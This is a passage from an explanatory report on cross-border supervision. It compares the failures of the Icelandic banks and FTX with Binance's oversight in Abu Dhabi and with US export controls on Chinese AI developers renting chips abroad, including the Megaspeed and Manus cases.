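The British government issued the freezing order under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which caused lasting anger in Iceland. Jännäri points out that the order used a separate part of the Act, which lets the government freeze assets to prevent harm to the British economy, rather than the anti-terrorism provisions. The Special Investigation Commission thought that Britain could have frozen the assets by conventional means. The commission inferred from British explanations that Britain wanted to "punish" Iceland for guaranteeing domestic deposits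 in full but not British ones. The order worked as an emergency form of ring-fencing, because it kept Landsbanki's British assets within reach of British claims.

The FSA had more control over Kaupthing's subsidiary, but the subsidiary's finances still depended on Iceland. It made 24-hour loans to its parent, renewed them repeatedly, and borrowed the same amount back for three months. British rules let it count the money due from its parent the next day as liquid funds. On paper this added £1.1 billion to its liquidity, although the two loans would have cancelled out in a consolidated account. When the subsidiary needed the money, Kaupthing could not pay. The FSA also believed that the subsidiary should have demanded £500 million in security from its parent, and the commission agreed.

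### Who paid the savers

Britain and the Netherlands compensated Icesave savers themselves and then tried to recover the money from Iceland. Larger depositors were treated differently. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opposed special help for local councils that had lost money but recommended compensating charities "on this occasion only", according to the UK Parliament's *Report on Icelandic banks* (2009).

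Iceland's deposit guarantee fund had too little money to meet its guarantees. In May 2008 it held 10 billion krónur, less than half a per cent of the 2,318 billion in deposits at the banks. The Special Investigation Commission found that the fund's rules had not changed as foreign deposits multiplied. In November 2008 Iceland agreed in principle to cover the guaranteed minimum with loans from the governments concerned, but its voters rejected the terms in referendums in 2010 and 2011.

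The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European Economic Area law in Iceland, took the country to the EFTA Court, arguing that Iceland should have ensured payment of the minimum and had discriminated against foreign savers. The court dismissed the case on 28 January 2013, according to its *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* (2013). The directive required Iceland to set up a guarantee scheme financed by the banks. According to MLex's summary of the ruling, *EFTA Court* (2013), the directive did not require the state to cover losses that the scheme could not pay. The commentary *Iceland not responsible for the liabilities of its deposit insurance scheme* notes that the judges called the collapse an "enormous event".

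The ruling did not end the dispute. In February 2014 the British and Dutch authorities reportedly claimed up to €3.5 billion from the guarantee fund, according to European Sources Online (2013). Most of the money they recovered came from Landsbanki's remaining assets, because the Emergency Act had put depositors ahead of other unsecured creditors. By early 2016 the liquidators had paid these priority claims in full. As with BCCI, the eventual recovery was much better than anyone could have relied on when the bank failed.

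### Would the 1992 test have caught the problem?

The FME was weak in all three abilities that the Basel standards of 1992 required of a home authority:

- Obtaining reliable information on the group: until February 2008 Iceland's central bank collected regular liquidity reports mainly on the parent banks, and nobody had checked the figures on site. The first such checks were due in October 2008.
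- Preventing structures that hindered supervision: Jännäri reports that foreign supervisors asked the FME who was financing certain acquisitions, and that in some cases it did not know.
- Stopping banks from opening offices abroad: Icelandic law let the FME forbid a new branch only if it had good reason to think the bank's management or finances unsound.

A host that applied the test honestly in 2006 should have had serious doubts, since the last weakness was written into law and the FME's staff numbers were easy to find. But the banks themselves looked healthy. They had high credit ratings and unqualified audits, and they passed the FME's stress tests. The standards also covered supervision, not whether the home country could afford a rescue, and even an excellent FME could not have supplied the foreign currency Landsbanki needed.

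Under European law, Britain and the Netherlands could not refuse Landsbanki's branches on the ground that the FME was too weak, because the passport obliged each member to rely on the others' supervision. Both countries could still supervise the branches' liquidity, and the FSA used that power late and forcefully.

Kaupthing entered Britain by buying the investment bank Singer & Friedlander in 2005, not through the passport. The purchase needed the FSA's approval because Singer & Friedlander was licensed in Britain. A former chief executive of Singer & Friedlander had warned the FSA about Kaupthing's accounts and management, according to Bridging & Commercial's *FSA branded 'impotent' by MPs*. The FSA said it would not interfere with a bank under Iceland's supervisor. The Bank of England had deferred to Luxembourg over BCCI in much the same way, so changing the passport rules alone would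 not have solved the problem.

### Colleges and European supervision after 2008

BCCI had a supervisory college but no capable home authority. The FME, the Icelandic banks' home authority, had no colleges for them, although it planned to set some up by the end of 2008. It also had no formal cooperation agreements with the supervisors of Britain, the Netherlands, Germany or Luxembourg.

Iceland's banks issued debt to one another and used it as security for loans from central banks, including Luxembourg's. Bankers called these securities "love letters", and they would be worth little if the banks failed together. Authorities in Luxembourg and Iceland each saw part of this borrowing but discussed it only in 2008. A college of supervisors might have exposed the practice earlier.

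In 2009 the European Union made supervisory colleges compulsory for banking groups with subsidiaries or significant branches in other member states. Home and host authorities had to try to agree on capital requirements for a group and its subsidiaries. The European Banking Authority, which opened in 2011, could settle some disputes with binding decisions. The Union also raised the minimum deposit guarantee to €100,000 by the end of 2010. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, which gave them a home authority closer to their size.

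These changes would have only partly helped British and Dutch supervisors. As hosts to a significant branch, they would have had a seat in Landsbanki's supervisory college, but no vote on its capital. Iceland does not use the euro, so the FME would still have been the home authority.

### The case for host ring-fencing, and its cost

A host that cannot rely on the home authority can require a foreign bank to hold capital and liquid assets locally, usually in a subsidiary. The countries whose savers were at risk in 2008 had to compensate them, so they had good reason to want assets within reach. Kaupthing's case shows that a subsidiary is not enough on its own. The host must also limit how much the subsidiary lends to its parent, and must not count the parent's promises as liquid funds.

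The drawback is that a group can no longer send money where it is needed. Suppose a bank operates in three countries, and savers in any one of them might suddenly withdraw 100. If withdrawals hit only one country at a time, a shared reserve of 100 is enough. If each host country requires its own reserve, the bank must hold 300 and cannot lend the extra 200. But if savers in all three countries run at once, as they may when they doubt the whole bank, the shared reserve covers only a third of the withdrawals.

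Ring-fencing can also bring down the parent if hosts impose it during a crisis. Britain's action against Kaupthing's subsidiary triggered a default by the whole group, although Kaupthing was already in serious difficulty. Since then, several hosts have set their requirements in advance. The United States adopted a rule in 2014 requiring the largest foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a local holding company with its own capital. British supervisors generally expect foreign banks that take substantial retail deposits to do so through a subsidiary.

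Landsbanki could probably have met such a requirement in October 2006, when Icesave had just opened and the bank could still raise money. By July 2008 it would have had to find sound assets for nearly £5 billion of deposits, while its other creditors were already worried about being repaid.

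## FTX: a crypto exchange with many regulators and no lead one

Each of Iceland's banks had one authority responsible for the whole group, though it was too small for the job. The crypto exchange FTX had regulators in several countries, but none was responsible for the whole group when it filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 11 November 2022. A crypto exchange lets customers buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, and it usually holds their coins and cash between trades. Sam Bankman-Fried, an American, founded FTX in 2019 with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, and was running it from the Bahamas when it failed.

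### Four groups of companies with one owner

John Ray, an insolvency specialist who had worked on the collapse of the energy company Enron, became FTX's chief executive on the day of the bankruptcy. Six days later, Ray (2022) sorted the FTX companies into four groups in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*.

| Main company | Business | Registered in | Regulators and licences | Auditor for 2021 | Bankman-Fried's share |
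|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Trading | FTX.com, the exchange for customers outside the United States | Antigua | Licences or registrations in some countries, including Japan and EU members | Prager Metis | 75% |
| West Realm Shires | FTX US, the American exchange, and LedgerX, a derivatives exchange | Delaware | US Treasury registration and state licences for FTX US; a federal derivatives licence for LedgerX | Armanino | 53% |
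| Alameda Research | Trading for its owners' profit | Delaware, with companies in 13 other places | None listed | None found | 90% |
| Clifton Bay Investments | Private investments | Delaware, with related companies in the British Virgin Islands | None listed | None found | 67% |

The four had no common holding company, but Bankman-Fried owned most of each. If a supervisor had asked FTX Trading for consolidated accounts, those accounts would have left out Alameda, just as BCCI's left out ICIC. The parallel-owned banks in the Basel Committee's 1996 report had the same ownership structure.

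FTX's internal controls were poor. It had no accounting department and no accurate list of its bank accounts, and many of its companies had never held a board meeting. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis. Ray advised the court not to rely on the financial statements that the two auditors had approved.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

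Evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial in New York in 2023 showed that Alameda took customers' money in two ways:

1. FTX.com at first had no bank account of its own for customers' dollars. Customers wired the money to accounts belonging to Alameda or to North Dimension, a Delaware company on Alameda's side of the group. FTX credited the customers with the deposits, but Alameda had the cash and spent it.
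2. Wang testified that FTX's software let Alameda's balance on the exchange fall below zero, with a credit line of $65 billion. Alameda could therefore withdraw coins and dollars that belonged to other customers.

FTX automatically closed ordinary borrowers' positions if their collateral lost too much value. Ray found that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of this procedure. By the end of September 2022, Alameda's balance sheet included $4.1 billion in loans to insiders and related companies. Bankman-Fried had borrowed $1 billion and Singh $543 million.

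FTX Trading's own balance sheet for that date showed no shortage. It listed assets of $2.26 billion and debts of $466 million, which suggested a surplus of about $1.8 billion. But it left out both the coins that customers had deposited and the exchange's debt to those customers. This omission is harmless if the exchange still has all the coins. If it owes customers $100 worth of coins and has only $20 worth left, however, the accounts don't show the $80 shortfall. BCCI's unrecorded deposits had the same effect.

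On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. As with BCCI's loans against its own shares, the value of these assets depended on confidence in the group. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX stopped paying them on 8 November.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

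### Hsu's comparison with BCCI

In his March 2023 speech to international bankers, Hsu called the similarities between BCCI and FTX "striking". He argued that both had operated in so many jurisdictions that they were "effectively nowhere".

The most important similarity between FTX and BCCI was that neither had a lead authority able to form a view of the whole firm. Ray's declaration supports this. American states, three federal agencies and several foreign regulators each oversaw some part of FTX, and no regulator appears to have overseen Alameda at all. FTX was in one respect harder to supervise than BCCI, which had a holding company in Luxembourg that a supervisor could have been made responsible for.

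Hsu also said that regulators had no established framework for sharing information about either firm. This is fair for FTX, since securities regulators could ask one another for evidence in enforcement cases but had no standing group that met to discuss the firm. The claim is too strong for BCCI, because bank supervisors had the Concordat and, later, a college for BCCI itself. The college's members still did not act, so a similar college for FTX might not have been enough.

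Hsu also said that both firms used several auditors "to ensure that no one could have a holistic view". FTX had two audit firms, and BCCI had divided its audit until 1987. But Ray gives no evidence that FTX chose two firms in order to hide anything, and a single auditor for both exchanges would still have missed Alameda's accounts unless it insisted on seeing them. The more serious gap was that Alameda, which had the customers' money, apparently had no auditor.

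### Three objections

Hsu conceded that FTX was not a bank. A bank's supervisor has to judge its loans and capital, but FTX.com was supposed to keep customers' assets available and not lend them out. Its supervisor would mainly have needed to check that the assets were there, which is much simpler and may not require consolidated accounts.

FTX also had a regulator in the Bahamas, where its managers worked. The Securities Commission of the Bahamas had registered a local subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, and froze its assets on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States. But Ray describes that subsidiary as a service provider to FTX Trading, the Antiguan company that ran FTX.com. The subsidiary held about 7 per cent of FTX Trading's consolidated assets, according to the group's own unreliable figures. The Bahamian regulator was in much the same position as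 the Bank of England with BCCI, because the managers were nearby but the main company was chartered elsewhere.

The American and Bahamian proceedings then came into conflict. ION Analytics' *New FTX CEO alleges ‘complete failure of corporate controls’* reports that Ray's team accused the Bahamian government of ignoring the American court's protection of FTX's assets. His lawyers also objected to a second American court hearing the Bahamian liquidators' case.

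The third objection is that any competent local inspector could have found the fraud, and much of it was simple enough for that. An inspector could have asked FTX.com for a list of what it owed customers and compared the total with what it held in its bank accounts and wallets, which store the digital keys that control coins. Ray found that FTX failed to make this comparison daily. The dollar deposits alone would have raised questions, because they had gone to another company's bank accounts.

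This objection weakens the claim that consolidated supervision is the only remedy, but it leaves open who should have sent the inspector. The main company was in Antigua, the managers were in the Bahamas, and the customers were all over the world. Separate local inspections can also miss a shortage if a group can move the same coins from one subsidiary to another between visits. Preventing that requires inspections on the same day or rules that stop a subsidiary's coins from leaving it.

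### The Japanese subsidiary

After large thefts from two Tokyo exchanges, Japan required crypto exchanges to hold customers' cash in trust and at least 95 per cent of customers' crypto in "cold" wallets, which have no internet connection. They could keep the rest in online "hot" wallets if they set aside matching crypto of their own. On 10 November 2022 Japan's financial regulator also ordered FTX Japan to keep its assets in the country.

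FTX Japan went into the American bankruptcy with the rest of the group, but its customers could withdraw their money and coins from February 2023. Most other FTX customers waited until at least February 2025. They then received the dollar value of their holdings at November 2022 prices, plus interest. This repaid them in full in dollar terms, partly because FTX's investments, including shares in the AI company Anthropic, had risen in value. But the price of bitcoin had risen more than fivefold in the meantime, and FTX Japan's customers had been able to keep their coins.

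LedgerX, the American derivatives exchange, is a second example. Its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, supervised how it held customers' assets. Ray found that LedgerX was solvent and that Bankman-Fried and Wang did not control access to its digital assets. LedgerX held $303 million of the $564 million in cash that Ray could locate across all four groups.

A licence alone did not give this protection. FTX US had licences from many states, yet the two founders controlled its digital assets and it went bankrupt. Customers did better where a regulator had made sure the rest of the group could not take their assets. BCCI's depositors in Hong Kong were repaid in full for a similar reason. The protection was local, though, and FTX.com customers elsewhere had no regulator to impose it.

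### International and European rules since 2022

G20 governments asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together their finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to coordinate a response. In 2023 the FSB completed a framework based on the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation", as Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB Thematic Peer Review on the FSB Global Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains. One recommendation covers firms that combine several activities, such as running an exchange and trading on it, and extends to their affiliates, which would include Alameda. But the framework is not binding and does not assign a lead authority to each corporate group.

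Adoption has been uneven. The FSB (2025) reviewed progress as of August 2025 and found gaps that create opportunities for regulatory arbitrage. Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025) gives the figures for frameworks that address risks to financial stability:

| Stage | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final framework in place | 11 | 39% |
| Consulting on or finalising one | 8 | 29% |
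| Partial framework | 3 | 11% |
| Early stage | 6 | 21% |

Cooperation between countries was weaker still. The review called it "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient", according to PYMNTS. Linklaters' *FSB and IOSCO review crypto regulation around the world* notes that the international body of securities regulators similarly concluded that cooperation had to go beyond enforcement cases. Regulators who share information only in enforcement cases tend to do so after something has gone wrong.

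The European Union went further with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which is binding. A licence from one member state is valid in all 27, as it is for banks. Exchanges must keep customers' assets separate from their own. MiCA also adopts the close-links rule that Europe wrote after BCCI, so a European regulator could have refused FTX a licence because of its links to Alameda, without proof of fraud. But the licence covers the European company, and MiCA makes no authority responsible for the group's business elsewhere.

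Binance, the largest exchange, applied for a licence under these rules in Greece in 2026. The application failed shortly before the deadline at the end of June. *Binance vows to stay in Europe despite licence setback*, by Howcroft, O'Donnell and Canepa, cites two people who said that regulators in Greece, Ireland and Latvia had all resisted. The regulators' worries included Binance's complex international structure and its past penalties for money laundering. One of the two people said the three regulators had coordinated closely.

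If that account is right, they did together what host authorities had failed to do with BCCI, so Binance could not simply find a more lenient country. Enforcing the refusal took longer. In October, Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) reported that EU regulators were still questioning Binance about unlicensed business. In November, Liberal TR Haber's *Binance to Close Affected EU Accounts by End of 2026* (2026) reported that the affected accounts would close by the end of the year.

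### Whether Binance now has a lead authority

In March 2023 Hsu said that no crypto platform was subject to consolidated supervision. Binance has since come closest among the large exchanges. In December 2025 the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), which regulates Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, authorised Binance's worldwide platform, Binance.com. Three local companies have run the platform since 5 January 2026. One operates the exchange, one clears trades and holds customers' assets, and one acts as a broker.

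This is an improvement on FTX, whose main exchange had no regulator with authority over its worldwide business. The FSRA can demand information about the platform and about how it stores customers' assets. To supervise the whole group and meet the 1992 Basel test for a home authority, it would also need powers over Binance's other companies. The announcement, Binance (2025), describes the duties of the three local companies and mentions no such powers. Binance wrote the text, and the financial centre published it with a notice that it was not an official statement.

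In the announcement, Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said its global operations "remain distributed". He declined to confirm that Abu Dhabi would be its headquarters, according to EnterpriseAM. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, served a US prison sentence over failures in the exchange's anti-money-laundering controls and later received a pardon. In February 2026 he said he was still its ultimate beneficial owner, Howcroft and colleagues report. After FTX, a supervisor would want to know what else the owner controls and whether any of it trades with the exchange.

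On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion in crypto from Binance's hot wallets. The FSRA issued a statement the next day, and customers withdrew $5 billion, according to Popowicz (2026) in *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*. By December, the regulator was reviewing Binance's governance, its outside suppliers and how it divided assets between hot and cold wallets, but had not formally found that suppliers were to blame, according to The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026).

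One authority could therefore examine custody for the whole platform, which nobody could have done at FTX. But attackers had been inside Binance's systems for months before the theft, and a supervisor can check the balance of hot and cold wallets in advance. Japan's 95 per cent rule limits how much an attacker can take from hot wallets.

According to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026), Binance said that it had replaced customers' losses from company funds and internal reserves, and about $2.85 billion of the stolen crypto had been frozen or intercepted. That leaves roughly $3.5 billion for the group to bear if it recovers nothing more. To judge whether Binance can afford that, the FSRA would need to know which company supplied the money, whether it borrowed any of it, and what the rest of the group owes. Only consolidated accounts that include every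 company under the same owner could show this.

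## Chinese AI companies and rented computing power abroad

Like a crypto exchange, an AI company can have its owners, equipment and customers in different countries. A Chinese developer may train its models on American chips in a Malaysian data centre run by a Singaporean company. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers rented the same chips in third countries. In November 2026 the United States restricted these rentals too, using a test based on the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

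### Why renting was legal

A developer can use a chip without possessing it by sending its data to a data centre, paying for computing time and downloading the finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both decisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier therefore needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, but a data centre in Malaysia could rent the same chip to a Shanghai company without one.

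This was jurisdictional arbitrage, although the data centre did real work, unlike BCCI's booking centre in the Cayman Islands. Developers did not need a fast connection to the data centre. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there and take them home. Malaysia's government was still checking the report.

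### What each party could see at Megaspeed

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips and split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of chips from the American company Nvidia. Most came through the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying China's military. Megaspeed placed the chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve customers in China. Thairath Online names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main customers.

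None of the four parties involved had a full view of the arrangement.

| Party | What it could see | What it could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, the chip maker | Its own sales, and the chips in place when its staff visited | What customers ran on the chips, or where chips went between visits |
| Megaspeed, the data-centre operator | Its chips, its direct customers and how much computing they used | Who stood behind a customer |
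| Singapore's government | Megaspeed's company records and managers in Singapore | Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and American suppliers' records |
| Washington | American suppliers' records | Rentals, which needed no licence, and foreign sites unless the host government helped |

The American and Singaporean governments each needed information that the other could get more easily. In June 2025 American agents inspected Megaspeed together with Singaporean police. But *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore asked for information about the American server maker Supermicro in 2025 and received only limited help.

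Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. They could complete it without finding out who was using the servers.

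### Allegations and findings

The most serious allegation against Megaspeed is that it diverted chips into China, which would have been illegal even when renting chips abroad was legal. Crypto News Navigator cites customs records showing that Megaspeed imported 136,000 Nvidia processors into Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half were from the advanced Blackwell line, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the data centres. More than 60,000 Blackwell chips were therefore unaccounted for. They may have been in storage or at sites the staff did not visit, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

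The official findings are narrower than the allegation:

- **United States, investigation.** The Commerce Department began investigating potential export violations in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.
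- **United States, blacklisting.** In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any goods under American export controls, and officials will normally refuse it. The department's stated reason was a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that it did not state that any diversion had occurred.
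- **Singapore.** Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offences over the server declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It told CNA that it had hired an American law firm to count its processors and check its compliance (*Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The evidence so far supports the claim that Megaspeed bought chips on a large scale and rented chips to at least one major Chinese company, but it does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

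### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives this date, and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists the rule in that day's issue. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the Bureau collects public comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

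The rule contains two licence requirements. One depends on who uses a data centre, wherever it is. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Hong Kong counts as part of China. The company supplying the chips, not the Chinese customer, must obtain the licence.

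"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what Megaspeed imported.

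Data centres count together if their operator has linked them to share work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 8 million units at each of two sites. Each site is below the threshold on its own, but if the two are linked, the total is 16 million and the supplier needs a licence.

The Bureau also closed some obvious ways around the threshold. A company that already has the chips needs a licence before transferring them for a newly restricted use, even if it took no part in the original export. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote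 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Under the other requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. They don't need one if the recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, but they must then file monthly reports. Morrison Foerster describes this exclusion as applying only to the five-country requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with large Chinese customers would still be subject to the first requirement.

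| New shipment of advanced chips | Licence needed under the two requirements? |
|---|---|
| To a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, for local customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| To an American company's data centre in Malaysia, for European customers | No, but the exporter must report it |
| To the same American data centre, for a Chinese developer above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
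| To a German data centre, for a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer's ultimate parent |
| To the same German data centre, for a Chinese developer below the threshold | No |

The Bureau also made claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". The New York Times had reported, in its coverage of the Megaspeed case, that serving Chinese customers remotely could be unlawful if done on behalf of a Chinese company. The old position on cloud computing was therefore less certain than it seemed, and operators may face questions about rentals they believed were legal.

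### The test compared with consolidated supervision

Like consolidated supervision, the ultimate-parent test looks past the local company to the group that owns it, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it simply by opening a Singapore subsidiary. American officials had already used a similar test for sales. That January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a presumption of refusal for exports to companies with a parent in China, even if the user was outside China. In November the Bureau extended the approach to customers who only rent computing power.

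But the test establishes only where the group has its headquarters. Under the November rule, no authority has a duty like that of a bank's home authority, so nobody has to find out what a Chinese developer is building or whether its models are safe. The supplier has to investigate the customer's ownership but has no power to inspect the customer's premises or demand its records.

The purpose is different too. The Bureau wants to make it harder for companies from rival countries to train advanced models, according to a passage of the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). After BCCI, the Federal Reserve used access to the American market as leverage, and a foreign government could satisfy the Fed by improving bank supervision. Better safety practices won't help a Chinese developer pass the ultimate-parent test. Its only options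 are to seek a licence, stay below the threshold or change its ownership.

The Bureau also removed a category of export control for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A January 2025 rule had created that category, but the government never enforced the rule. The new licence requirements therefore apply to the chips used in data centres but not to the models trained there.

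### Customers behind intermediaries

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia. It asks a new Singapore company with local shareholders to sign the contract and pass on the computing power, so the share register shows no link to China. The rule still applies in principle, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, but the supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the arrangement.

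Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the facts. To uncover hidden customers, the Bureau requires suppliers to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks on direct or indirect ownership or control. If the Singapore company has no staff, no product and no visible source of money, a supplier that asks no questions takes a serious legal risk.

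Such checks have limits. BCCI's nominees deceived even the Federal Reserve when they bought First American, and a chip supplier has less authority than the Federal Reserve had. The supplier could demand proof of who pays and refuse customers who won't provide it, but it would struggle to disprove a well-prepared false answer.

The data-centre operator may have better evidence than the share register provides. It can see where users log in and how much computing they use, and it could make resellers identify their customers. But an intermediary can disguise a location, and engineers can travel with hard drives. The simplest way to avoid the requirement may be to stay below the threshold. A developer could do this without an intermediary by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would suit many small jobs, but training one very large model requires many chips working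 closely together.

### Manus and the limits of moving headquarters

Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved abroad instead. It became known in March 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. That summer it moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it for $2 billion in December (O'Melveny, *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus*, 2026).

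China treated the company as Chinese anyway. In March 2026 its authorities called Manus's two founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale. Its one-line statement, quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and concludes that moving abroad does not protect technology or staff with Chinese origins. A Chinese lawyer told Yicai Global (*China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*) that the move to Singapore may itself have broken China's technology export controls.

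The order ended Meta's acquisition of Manus. In August 2026 Manus prepared to resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By September its founders were back in control, but its future ownership was unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks about the Chinese technology group Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

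If the November rule had applied throughout this period, the answer for Manus would have kept changing.

| Period | Where Manus belonged | Chinese under the American test? |
|---|---|---|
| Until summer 2025 | Headquarters in China | Yes |
| Summer to December 2025 | Headquarters in Singapore | No, unless its ultimate parent was in China |
| After the sale to Meta | American ultimate parent | No |
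| After the sale's reversal | Singapore base, ownership unsettled | It depends on who ends up controlling it |

Manus's founders and technology stayed largely the same while its legal classification changed. A headquarters test is still better than one based on registration, because a company must move its managers, not just its paperwork, to change the result. BCCI SA, which was chartered in Luxembourg but managed from London, would have counted as British. But the test can miss a government's power over individuals. China could still restrict Manus's founders after the company had moved its headquarters and become American-owned.

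China's approach is harder to escape because it follows the technology and the people. It is also harder to predict because the commission did not explain which connection to China was decisive. Both governments looked beyond Manus's local company, but neither approach assigned anyone to supervise the safety of Manus's agents. Laws on the safety of AI developers would have to assign a supervisor.

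### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises concerns about the rule's choice of countries, the capacity to enforce it and the cost of compliance. The first concern is the easiest to answer because, although operators could escape the destination requirement by building in a sixth country, the restriction on large Chinese customers applies everywhere.

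Enforcement capacity is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count chips, but to find out who has been using them remotely, they would also need contracts, payment records and usage logs from operators in many countries. The Megaspeed investigation was already in its third year when the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. The listing can block new supplies, but it does not recover chips that have already left the data centres.

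The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce a rule it did not write. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this had never happened with a Bureau rule before. This does not make the rule unworkable, but it makes the Bureau's staffing and commitment more important to watch.

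The government is relying on the threat of penalties as well as due diligence. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or further additions to the Entity List. This gives host governments a reason to cooperate but does not change what their own laws allow them to investigate. The day after the Megaspeed listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised firm action against companies that broke the law, but said Singapore was looking at possible breaches of its own laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

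## Supervising an AI developer spread over several countries

The American rule on rented chips does not make anyone responsible for checking whether a developer's models are safe. Safety laws in the European Union and three American states provide for some of this checking. An invented company, Brindle, illustrates how much of a multinational developer regulators could see under these laws.

### An invented company in four countries

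Brindle is a group of four companies:

- Brindle Holdings, the parent, is in country A, where the directors work.
- Brindle Training runs a data centre in country B and trains the group's AI models there.
- Brindle Cloud, in country C, gives the models further training, stores them and serves them to customers over the internet.
- Brindle Agents, in country D, sells AI agents that work for local banks and hospitals.

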